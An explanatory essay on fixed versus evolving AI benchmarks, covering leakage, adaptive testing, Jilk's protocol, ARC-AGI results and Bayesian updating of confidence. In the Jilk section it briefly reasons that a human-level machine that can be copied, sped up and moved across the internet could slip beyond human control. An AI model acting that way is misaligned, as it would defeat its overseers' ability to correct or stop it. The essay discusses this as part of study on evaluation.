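# Evolving and Fixed Sets of Test Items in Evaluating AI Capabilities

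## What it means for a test to be fixed or evolving

Researchers find out what an AI system can do by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its answers. Each question or task, together with the rule for scoring the answer, is a test item. An item can be as small as a picture of a handwritten digit with its correct label, or as large as a programming job that takes hours, with a program that checks the finished work. The item pool is all the items from which a tester may draw a test. Some tests use a fixed set of items, which stays the same for every system and date. Others use an evolving set, in which people add or replace items over time. Machine learning researchers call a standard test of either kind a benchmark.

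### From a score to an ability

Most scores are an average over all the items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But people rarely care about those particular items for their own sake. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that answered 85.7% of the items correctly on MedQA, a set of medical questions. A hospital that wants to know whether such a system is fit to advise patients can't tell from this average. It can't even tell whether the model missed the other 14.3% because of its own limits, momentary lapses or badly written items.

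Learning something useful from a test score requires an inference. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares benchmarks to intelligence tests, with the model as the test taker and each piece of data as a test item. A modest inference extends the result from the test items to unseen items of the same kind. Researchers often want to conclude more. For example, they have used results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to draw conclusions about other collections of images, and then about progress in image classification as a whole. Each of these broader conclusions depends on assumptions that need evidence beyond the score.

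Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, defines ability more exactly, as a position on a scale inferred from patterns of right and wrong answers. It places the difficulty of each item on the same scale. Item response models, long used for school and university examinations, estimate ability and difficulty together.

### Why fixed sets became the norm

Part of the reason is that a funding agency needed to know what it was paying for. DARPA, the research arm of the US defence department, paid for much of the early work on AI. In the 1960s its researchers promised machine translation and machine vision within months or years, but failed to deliver them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, in the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework: concrete problems, public data for building the systems, and scoring on data that the builders had not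 seen. Bill Highleyman had already outlined much of this approach in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed the dataset to other researchers.

A fixed test gives every system the same items, so a gap between two scores cannot come from one system having drawn easier questions. A second laboratory can rerun the test to check a score, and an auditor can inspect each item. A score from five years ago also refers to the same questions as a score from today.

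Fixed sets also have a good record at ranking systems. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. So a fixed set seems decent for comparing two systems but much poorer for measuring how good either one is. Rankings are less stable on the benchmarks now common for language models, which combine many tasks into one score. Adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

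A fixed set of items removes one source of difference between scores, but others remain, so a comparison may still be uneven. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar interactive environment. The model scored 70.3% with the standard software that the organisers put around every model, and 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

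The statistical case for fixed sets rests on holding the test items back. Developers may do whatever they like with the training data, but they build the system without the test items, so it cannot do well on them by having memorised the answers. Statisticians distinguish two quantities here. The empirical error is the average error on the n items in the test:

empirical error = (1/n) × (error on item 1 + … + error on item n)

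The expected error is the average that the system would show over an unlimited supply of items from the same source. Only the empirical error is observable. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating it as an estimate of the expected error:

- The items are independent of the systems under test, which rules out training on them.
- The items are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
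- There are enough items for chance to average out.

The number of items a test needs depends on its purpose. For a system that would get 90% of all such items right, chance typically moves the score by about 3 percentage points on a test of 100 items, and by about 0.3 points on a test of 10,000. The conditions are sufficient, but weaker versions of each can also work, usually with wider error margins.

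An evolving set makes it harder to meet the condition that all items come from a single distribution. Next year's items may come from different sources and authors, and then an average over old and new items no longer estimates a single clear quantity.

Fixed sets make the independence condition harder to meet, because developers look at the scores and try again. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that if developers choose k systems without regard to the n test items, all k error estimates are accurate to within an amount on the order of √(log k / n). If developers instead use the scores to decide how to combine the systems, the bias can reach √(k / n). With 10,000 items and 100 systems, and ignoring constants, the first expression is about 2 percentage points and the second is 10. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, states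 that reusing test data, on the face of it, invalidates the guarantees.

Statistical theory implied that access to test sets should be tightly restricted, but practitioners put theirs online for anyone to download. Benchmarks still worked for longer than the theory gave reason to expect. One reason may be that developers share habits and starting points, which makes their systems similar, and testing 100 similar systems reduces a test set's reliability less than testing 100 unrelated ones would.

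### Why people change the items

Three problems lead testers to stop using a set of items they would otherwise keep. The first is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%. The second is leakage, when test items or their answers reach a system's developers or its training data. Leakage is hard to rule out for language models because they train on huge collections of web text that the tester cannot inspect. The third is that a designer can build a system for the test by working out what a known task requires and coding the solution directly. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021) calls this "test protocol engineering".

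### Four practices that are easy to confuse

Words such as "dynamic", "live" and "adaptive" cover several different ways of handling test items. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether new items ever enter the pool and whether two systems tested on the same day get the same items.

**Replacing a test with a new version.** The ARC-AGI series, devised by the researcher François Chollet, consists of puzzles meant to be unlike anything the system has seen. In December 2026 Faisal reported that the winning competition score on the private items of ARC-AGI-2 had risen within a year from 24.03% to 91.25%. ARC-AGI-3 had already come out in March, and the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. A new version may not measure the same thing as the old one. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes versions 1 and 2 as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and version 3 as a test of adapting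 on the fly to new interactive environments, so a lower score on version 3 than on version 2 doesn't show that anything got worse.

Some replacements only repair the earlier test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 a second version corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed 12. This is a far smaller change than a new version of ARC-AGI, but scores on the two versions still refer to different sets of problems.

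**Refreshing items on a schedule.** LiveBench draws questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects from recent competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, so that systems are less likely to have seen them in training. UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, a guide to running the test, states that the whole set is replaced every six months and that the makers delay publishing the newest questions. The makers' own abstract, *LiveBench*, describes monthly additions and updates. The two statements are compatible if each monthly update replaces only part of the set. LiveBench is in effect a series of short-lived fixed sets, because the items and scoring rules stay the same within each release, as Epoch AI's *LiveBench* points out. This allows like-for-like comparison of systems tested on the same release.

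Terminal-Bench, a self-described "continuous benchmark", lets the public propose new tasks. It tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. A proposal must pass automatic checks, an AI judge, trial runs by several agents, and human review before it enters the set. More than 100 contributors and reviewers worked on version 3.0, which launched with 74 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 but 33.8% of those in version 3.0.

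Tasks are also removed from this pool. For version 4.0, in the summer of 2026, Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because every current model in every leading family had solved them in five out of five attempts, and two more because solutions had become public. Removing a task that every model solves lowers every model's percentage, even though the models haven't changed. The makers therefore use version numbers to show users whether old results need a fresh run, need only regrading, or remain valid. The version number keeps changing, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), a contributor's page about an earlier release, now also lists results for version 4.1.

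A test that accepts questions from outside contributors can be either fixed or evolving. Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, has a public site for submitting questions, and organisers who gather items in that way can later freeze them into a fixed set. At the other extreme, Jilk's protocol never has a definitive set of questions.

**Computerized adaptive testing**, familiar from exams such as the GRE, chooses items for each system from a bank that does not grow. *Position* recommends it for AI, partly because large benchmarks take so much computing. Running one language model through all of HELM, a large benchmark suite, took over 4,000 GPU hours. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a bank of medical questions. The procedure picks the first item at random. After each answer,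 it updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the unused item most informative about a model at that level. It stops after a set number of items, between 50 and 500. The version in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) instead stops once the margin of error is small enough.

A model that keeps failing hard items will almost certainly fail harder ones, so there is little point in giving it those. If it solves an item of difficulty 0.6 and misses one of difficulty 0.8, its ability probably lies between the two, and the useful items are those near that level.

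A test that tailors its questions to each model is still fixed if no new items enter the bank, even though two models may get quite different questions on the same day. If the bank has leaked, or if the best systems can already solve everything in it, choosing items more cleverly will not help. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares this tailoring with a simpler method, picking one informative subset in advance and giving it to every model. The subset is ready to use at once, but it will contain items that are too easy or too hard to measure some of the models well.

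### Results as evidence

If the items keep changing, a running average becomes hard to interpret. An attractive alternative is to start from a claim about the system and treat each new result as evidence for or against it. Three terms from probability theory describe how that works.

Suppose someone walking home on a weekday evening wonders whether a neighbour is in. The neighbour usually is at that time, so the prior, which is the probability before seeing further evidence, is fairly high. The walker then sees a light in the kitchen window and becomes more confident. The probability after this evidence is the posterior. How much the walker's confidence should change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a lit window if the neighbour is in, divided by its probability if the neighbour is out. If the neighbour always switches off the lights before leaving, the ratio is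 very large and the neighbour is almost certainly in. If the neighbour leaves a lamp on a timer, the window is lit either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the posterior is about the same as the prior.

The same is true of test results. Take the claim that a system can solve the everyday reasoning problems that most people can. A right answer to a new problem supports the claim to the extent that a system without that ability would probably have got it wrong. If the answer had leaked, or if the designer had built the system around problems of exactly that form, a right answer was likely with or without the ability, so it is about as weak as evidence as the lamp on the timer.

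A score on a fixed set is evidence about a system, often a great deal of it at once, but running the same system through the same items again mostly confirms the score and adds little about what the system would do elsewhere. New items can add something, but they make results harder to compare, audit and repeat. The question is how much we can learn about a system from a growing body of results on changing items, and how much of what fixed sets do well we lose by letting the items change.

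## A protocol with no definitive question set

Jilk's protocol applies this kind of reasoning to the question of whether a non-human system can match people across the whole range of their thinking. No list of items defines the test. Anyone may write new items that meet a set of admission rules, and the result is a level of confidence in a claim about the system.

Jilk chose typical people as the yardstick because he expects a machine with all their major cognitive abilities to be hard to control. Its software could be copied quickly, run faster on better hardware and connect directly to other machines. If a machine lacks one of those abilities, people can probably find that weakness and exploit it. Jilk does not claim that the protocol would detect dangerous systems that think in a quite different way.

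### Setting a starting confidence

The tester begins with a claim about the system. Jilk's main example is that it thinks at least as well as a person, across as wide a range of problems and in as much depth. A weaker claim might be that it falls short in some areas, but not catastrophically.

The system then takes a baseline challenge made of items its designers could already have seen. A poor result counts against the claim, but a good one may be very weak evidence for it. Jilk's extreme case is a program that recognises each published item and looks up the answer in a database. It would get full marks on the baseline but fail on any other item.

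For this reason the tester also examines how the system works and what it trained on, and judges how well it would cope with unfamiliar items. Jilk accepts that this judgment is subjective, as part of a prior often is. He would mark a system down for seeming too inflexible to handle something new, but not merely for being a collection of separate algorithms. A system that does well on the baseline and has a promising design might start with a prior of 10% to 20%, which he considers relatively high. If the judgment is too harsh, later results can correct it.

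### Testing with new challenges

Different challengers then give the system challenges made of items its designers have never seen. A good result raises confidence moderately, and a very poor one lowers it sharply. This is because a system as able as a person across the board should seldom fail badly at something most people can do, whereas a much narrower system will sometimes succeed. Jilk suggests that success on a fairly hard and varied challenge might add 10% when confidence is low, but he offers the figure only as an example and gives no formula.

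He recommends running each challenge as a blind experiment. The testers first try the items on one group of people, then give the same items to the system and a new group of people. One set of graders marks all the answers without knowing which came from the system. This guards against bias and makes the results harder to manipulate. The testers can also look for patterns in the items the system got wrong, which may point to gaps in its training or a deeper fault in its design.

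### The admission rules

Each item is a page-sized image, and the answer is plain text. Suppose a challenger draws a bucket under a slowly running tap, with a large hole halfway up its side, and writes underneath, "Where will the water stop rising? Explain why." The system has to interpret the rough sketch, and a tidy written description would spare it part of that work. Jilk restricts answers to text mainly because text is easier to collect and score, and he concedes that the restriction may make the test too easy. People may use pencil and paper, and the system gets a digital equivalent, but neither may look anything up.

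The challenger also writes a rubric that gives each answer between 0 and 100 points. For the bucket question, it might give 60 points for "at the hole" and 40 for explaining that the water runs out there. A rubric may also allow only 0 or 100. A detailed rubric leaves graders less room to decide what counts as right after they have seen an answer.

Testers must try an item on a representative sample of people before it can count as viable. For open questions, Jilk proposes an average human score between 75% and 90%. If people score much lower, the item probably depends on specialist knowledge or is too ambiguous. Without a lower limit, a challenger could make any system fail by asking about medieval tax law, and developers would have to load their systems with obscure facts that have little to do with general ability. The upper limit excludes items so easy that a trivial program could pass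 them. Jilk expects the range to shift somewhat with experience, but he sets two firm limits: the average must never be below 50%, and no reasonably sized sample may score 100%.

Multiple-choice items need a somewhat higher range because people can guess. If 75% of people know the answer and the rest pick at random from four options, about 81% will answer correctly on average.

Sample size also matters. For a right-or-wrong item that 80% of the population would pass, chance typically moves the average by about 13 percentage points in a sample of 10 people and about 4 points in a sample of 100. Ten people are therefore too few to tell whether an item belongs in Jilk's range.

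Graders must also agree with one another. Several graders score the same human answers, and Jilk suggests that a standard deviation of about 5 points would be a good sign. Wide disagreement suggests that the marks depend on the graders' tastes or backgrounds, and it makes the average human score unreliable. The 5-point figure only really suits rubrics with partial credit, because on a right-or-wrong item a single dissenter among 20 graders produces a standard deviation of about 22 points.

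The respondents should be adults who share a first language, and perhaps a nationality. The graders come from the same population and have taught at high-school level or above. Members of too broad a population may have too little in common for most to pass any item, while too narrow a population can let in local trivia. Anyone who suspects that an item depends on local knowledge can try it on a wider group with the same first language, and can contest the item if the average falls below the threshold.

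Jilk assumes that items most people pass also make a fair test of a single typical person. This holds for average scores. If every item has an average human score of at least 75%, a randomly chosen person's expected score on the whole challenge is also at least 75%. But hardly anyone would pass every item. If 80% of people pass each of 20 right-or-wrong items, and success on one item is unrelated to success on another, only about 1% of people would get all 20 right. A system that misses a few items may still be as good as a typical person, so the fair comparison is with the human average over many items.

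Jilk writes that this assumption should be tested, but he reports no trial of the protocol. He recommends item types such as arithmetic word problems and questions about a character's motives in a short story, but gives no human scores for them and no results for any system.

### Why items must be new and the system must not change

Jilk requires new items to prevent test protocol engineering, in which a program passes because of its designers' thinking, without having the general ability the testers are looking for.

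The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published 25 of the test's 135 environments as a demonstration. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying the moves of human players. This program closely resembles Jilk's, which looks up answers in a database.

The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses, software that surrounds a model and manages its work, for three of the public environments. One harness, from Duke University, solved all three with about as many actions as people needed. On a variant of another environment, it raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different environment the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen environments, though the 97.1% score suggests that it sometimes does.

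New items give less protection if they closely resemble old ones. Developers can have a model generate and solve millions of practice tasks in the same format, and the foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the series' code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Jilk's format should be harder to cover with practice tasks, because a page can contain almost anything, but a challenger who wrote only variations on the leaking bucket would have the same problem.

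Used items end up in the baseline because a right answer is weak evidence of general ability once the designers may have seen the item. Such an item can still expose a poor system and help developers find out what theirs gets wrong. Jilk wants to keep items secret for as long as possible, since establishing that an item is viable takes effort and money. Third parties would test the system through a software interface so that its developers never see the questions. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a small risk of leakage remains, because models that run behind an external interface must still receive the items.

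Every challenge must go to the same system, with the same data and training. Otherwise the designers could modify the system after each failure by adding a solution for the latest kind of item. A long run of passes would then come from a series of different systems, and would be poor evidence that any one of them can handle something new. A bright and motivated person should be able to do well on many such items without studying in between, and Jilk holds machines to the same standard.

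This rule is awkward for commercial models, which change every few weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, and GPT-6.2 in November. Strictly, each model needs its own prior and series of challenges, and challengers may have barely started on one model before the next is released. One version's record can reasonably inform the next version's prior, which reduces the problem a little.

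It can also be unclear what counts as the system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. On the most natural reading of Jilk's rule, the harness is part of the system, so testers would have to keep separate confidence levels for the two setups. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels each one.

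Some systems change during a test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries built for the 2026 ARC Prize contest, whose best public leaderboard scores were 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. One ARC-AGI-3 entry switched to a different set of model weights after six hours. Under Jilk's rule, the entry could still count as one system if its designers had fixed the switch in advance, but not if they had decided on it after seeing how the test was going.

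ARC Prize keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, arguing that their scores partly measure their designers' intelligence. Jilk does not exclude them. He would let Frieder's agents take the test, perhaps with a low prior, and see how they handled items very different from ARC puzzles.

### How ARC-AGI compares

The ARC-AGI series is perhaps the closest thing to a large-scale trial of Jilk's approach. Its makers also look for tasks that people can do without special preparation and machines cannot, and they write new ones as machines catch up. But a central team chooses the items, whereas Jilk would let anyone contribute, and ARC-AGI's human check on each item is weaker than the one he proposes.

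For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each candidate environment. An environment qualified for consideration if at least two of them solved every level on their first encounter with it, and many environments had six or more solvers. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates. The rule for ARC-AGI-2 was similar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each task and at least two solved it. An environment that only two people in ten can solve would fall far below Jilk's 50% limit, unless the rubric gave substantial credit for solving part of it.

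The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, meaning that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The difference was already visible on ARC-AGI-1, where two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private items, while crowd-workers in a separate study of 1,729 people, cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, averaged 76% on the training items and 64% on the public evaluation items. Only the 76% average is within Jilk's preferred range.

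By November 2026 the leading models were close to the top of all three versions, according to ARC Prize:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores do not come from the standard harness, on which Faisal reports a best result of 81.2%, by Fable 5.2. Even that is far above the 0.5% that the best of the leading models scored at the launch in March. Jilk hoped that repeated challenges would give some warning as machines approached the human level, but he acknowledged that a system might fail at almost everything until a single innovation changed that. ARC-AGI-3 scores took about half a year to rise from almost zero to the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra achieved with the standard harness.

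With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. In this respect, ARC Prize sets a higher standard than Jilk, whose human average includes people who fail.

### Disputes about moved goalposts

Arguments about AI often end with one side accusing the other of moving the goalposts. Jilk argues that if promoters insist their system is at the human level even though it does badly on the test items, one can point out that most people pass these items and ask what the system lacks. Jilk also argues that if sceptics still deny that a successful system is at the human level, they must produce viable items that it fails.

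François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, proposed a similar criterion for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in December 2024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

Both proposals allow the items to keep changing as long as the claim and the standard for a fair item stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 mostly meets this condition. Its makers said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that AGI had arrived, so they were consistent when they declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI in September. The human standard is the weak point, because if only two people in ten can solve an environment, a promoter can fairly respond to a model's failure by saying that most people fail too.

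This objection could become more serious with ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal describes as a test of inventing new ideas. Jilk points out that most people's creativity is fairly limited, and the creative tasks he proposes are modest, such as thinking of a use for a pen other than writing. If typical people cannot do what ARC-AGI-4 requires, a promoter would be right to object that it tests a different claim from the one its predecessors tested.

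Sceptics also have no deadline, so on Chollet's criterion an observer can see only that nobody has created such a task lately, not that creating one has become impossible. Jilk's graded confidence suits this situation better, because confidence can keep rising while the sceptics find nothing. But how far it should rise depends on how hard they have looked. Similarly, a single failure found after thousands of attempts shows much less than one found on the first try.

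Other disputes are about the format. A sceptic may accept every result and still object that a page of questions is a poor sample of what people do. Similarly, the abstract of *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, says that AI systems have beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities yet still struggle, in unhumanlike ways, with real tasks that need the same abilities. Jilk leaves some room to respond, since he would allow a move to image answers if text answers prove too easy. That may well be an improvement, but a promoter whose system had just passed could reasonably call it moving the goalposts.

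Promoters can also dispute the test conditions, as OpenAI did when it objected to the settings used for GPT-5.6. The protocol cannot settle some disagreements at all, such as whether a system that passes understands anything. In John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols gives good answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Jilk does not try to refute this argument. A system that passes compares well with people, but Jilk leaves the question of understanding to others.

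The protocol can probably settle disputes between people who have agreed in advance on the claim, the format and the test conditions, but it doesn't require anyone to agree on them. It would still be useful, because a sceptic would have to be specific and a promoter couldn't blame obscure questions.

### Learning, bodies and culture

One objection Jilk considers is that a system which may not train between challenges cannot show that it can learn. He replies that an item can teach something new and then require the respondent to use it, though he concedes that this misses some kinds of long-term learning. ARC-AGI-3 goes further in testing learning, because players must discover the rules and the goal for themselves and build on them over several levels.

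He also concedes that written answers cannot show whether a system could control a body. He suspects that a system would need a real or simulated body during training to answer some questions about space and movement. Physical movement matters less for his purposes, because a system that can move around the internet may already be beyond control.

Jilk doubts that anyone can separate people's cognitive abilities from their background knowledge, so he relies on knowledge that nearly everyone in the chosen population shares. ARC-AGI-3 is instead designed to exclude such knowledge. Its environments contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, geometry and simple physics. This is fairer to a system that knows little about human life, but it leaves out much of ordinary thinking, such as working out why a friend is upset.

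### Expert and superhuman ability

An item that 80% of adults pass cannot show whether a system is as good as a leading surgeon. A long run of perfect results would be strong evidence that the system is at least as able as a typical person, but would not show how much more able it is. Faisal notes that in 2026 Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Items chosen because most adults can pass them would not have shown that a system could contribute to such a proof.

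Jilk accepts this limit because he thinks typical human abilities would be enough to make a machine dangerous if it could also be copied and sped up. ARC Prize (2025) likewise chose to avoid "superhuman exam questions" and concentrate on basic abilities that machines lacked.

Testers could adapt the protocol to experts by changing the population. To test a claim about heart medicine, for example, they might admit items on which practising cardiologists average between 75% and 90%. Jilk does not propose this, and it would be harder to run, because cardiologists are scarcer and more expensive than members of the public and may disagree about the right answer. Since the test would now partly measure specialist knowledge, the testers would also have to change the rule against it and find another way to exclude questions that only a few cardiologists could be expected to answer.

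There is no population to sample for superhuman ability. Testers can sometimes get around this by measuring how well a system does a task that people can also do. For example, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks people can solve. Most of this advantage is not visible in the official score, because the score limits the credit for beating the baseline and cannot exceed 100%. Solving a puzzle in half as many moves also doesn't show that a system could solve one that no person can.

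Testers could instead use problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions they can check, such as open conjectures in mathematics. Success would be very strong evidence, but failure would be weak evidence because the problem might be beyond any system or have no solution. Jilk can lower confidence sharply after a failure only because he knows that most people pass the same items.

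## How each new result changes confidence

Jilk recommends cutting confidence sharply after a very poor result and raising it only moderately after a good one. This advice follows from ordinary probability theory once a tester has settled how likely a system is to pass a challenge if the claim about it is true, and how likely it is to pass if the claim is false. Jilk does not supply these two probabilities.

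### The update in odds form

The calculation is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 80% means odds of 4, and 15% means odds of about 0.18. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the claim after a result, and the probability of its denial (the bar means "given"):

P(claim | result) = P(result | claim) × P(claim) / P(result)

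P(denial | result) = P(result | denial) × P(denial) / P(result)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(result), which is hard to estimate directly, and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that a system thinks at least as well as a typical person in every area, and the tester starts with 15% confidence in it, the middle of Jilk's range. Suppose also, for illustration, that the system passes a new challenge with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and a failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

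| Result | Odds afterwards | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.18 | 15% |
| First pass | 0.34 | 25% |
| Second pass | 0.64 | 39% |
| Third pass | 1.21 | 55% |
| Fourth pass | 2.30 | 70% |
| Fifth pass | 4.37 | 81% |
| Then one failure | 0.44 | 30% |

The order of the results doesn't affect the final confidence. If the failure had come first, confidence would have dropped to under 2%, and the five passes would then have raised it to the same 30%. This calculation assumes that the results are independent, which may not be true of real challenges.

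### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

In the example, a pass roughly doubles the odds and a failure divides them by ten, so it takes four passes to make up for one failure. Half of the systems that fall short of the claim also pass, which makes a pass weak evidence for the claim. A failure is strong evidence against it because a system that fits the claim fails only one time in twenty.

The asymmetry also follows from what the tester expects. At 81% confidence, the tester should give the system an 87% chance of passing the sixth challenge. A pass would raise confidence by about 8 percentage points and a failure would lower it by about 51. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise and fall cancel out. They always do in Bayesian reasoning, because a tester who expected to be more confident after the next challenge should be more confident already. Since the two must balance,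 a pass can raise confidence less when the tester thinks it more likely.

Jilk's example of adding 10 points for a success fits this calculation when confidence is low. Going from 15% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, almost exactly the ratio used above. But going from 45% to 55% takes a ratio of only 1.5, and going from 85% to 95% takes 3.4. Testers therefore shouldn't use Jilk's example as a scoring rule, because always adding 10 points would mean treating the same kind of result as stronger or weaker evidence depending on how confident they already were. A tester who started at 15% and followed that rule would reach 65% after five passes, whereas updating the odds gives 81%, and would reach an impossible 105% after nine.

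### What makes an item informative

The same arithmetic applies to a single item. An item is informative if systems that fit the claim would perform very differently on it from systems that don't. The table starts from 15% each time.

| Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 16% | 8% |
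| 0.95 | 0.50 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 63% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 64% | 8% |

Even weak systems usually pass the item in the first row. Five passes on such items would raise confidence only from 15% to 19%, but a tester who mistook them for items of the second kind would raise it to 81%. This is how the easy items that Jilk warns about produce false positives. Failing an easy item still halves the odds, so these items can help screen out poor systems.

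The last row reverses the usual asymmetry, as unsolved problems do: a pass is strong evidence and a failure says fairly little.

A tester needs to know how often a system as able as a typical person should get an item right, and how often a weaker system would. Jilk's admission rules cover only the first, by trying the item on a sample of people. Most adults might do equally well on a multiplication problem and on a question about why a character in a story lied, but a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication.

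Where possible, it is also better to use a system's exact score than only whether it passed. Suppose a test has 20 right-or-wrong items, and a system that matches a typical person gets each one right with probability 0.8, while a weaker system does so with probability 0.6. If the pass mark is 13, the first system passes 97% of the time and the second 42%, so a pass favours the claim that the system matches a typical person by a ratio of about 2.3. But a score of exactly 13 is about three times as likely from the weaker system, so a tester who recorded only "pass" would become more confident in the claim when they should become less confident. A score of 16 favours the claim by a ratio of about 6, and a perfect 20 by about 315.

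Testers can also choose the next run by estimating which result would teach them most. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. The method keeps a range of plausible pass rates for every prompt and updates it after each run. It then picks the prompt whose next run should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold. On two tests of AI agents, it needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than spreading runs evenly. It gained little on JailbreakBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt.

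### What a run of passes supports

A long run of passes can support several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the system will pass the next challenge. Another is that it passes a high share of all challenges, say more than 90%. The strongest is that it would pass every challenge the rules allow.

In the running example, after 20 independent passes, the tester would be more than 99.9% confident that the system thinks at least as well as a typical person. But the chance of another pass would still be only 95%, because even a system that fits the claim should fail about five challenges in a hundred. The chance of passing the next 100 in a row would be about 0.6%, so the tester should also be nearly certain that the system will fail at least one of them.

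The example allows only two pass rates, 0.95 and 0.5. A tester with little idea of the true rate might instead treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the 18th century to work out how strongly past repetitions of an event support expecting another. Under this prior, the probability of n passes in a row, before any testing, is the average of θⁿ over all pass rates θ, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability that z more passes follow n passes is therefore 1/(n + z + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1):

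P(next z all pass | n passes so far) = (n + 1) / (n + z + 1)

With z = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. After 20 passes in a row, the chance of passing the next challenge is 21/22, or about 95%. The chance of passing all of the next 100 is 21/121, or about 17%. As z grows without limit, the probability approaches zero, so the claim that the system would pass every challenge has probability zero, however long the run of passes.

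Passes support the claim about a high share much more strongly than the universal claim. After 20 passes, the uniform prior gives an 89% chance that the true pass rate is above 90%, and a 19% chance that it is above 99%. If the system then genuinely failed once, the 89% would drop to 66%, and the universal claim would be disproved.

The philosopher C. D. Broad worked through the same problem for a finite collection in 1918. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the result to Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. If every possible number of successes in a pool of N items is equally likely at the start, and n randomly chosen items are all successes, then the chance that all N items would be successes is (n + 1)/(N + 1). The chance that the next item will be a success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the pool.

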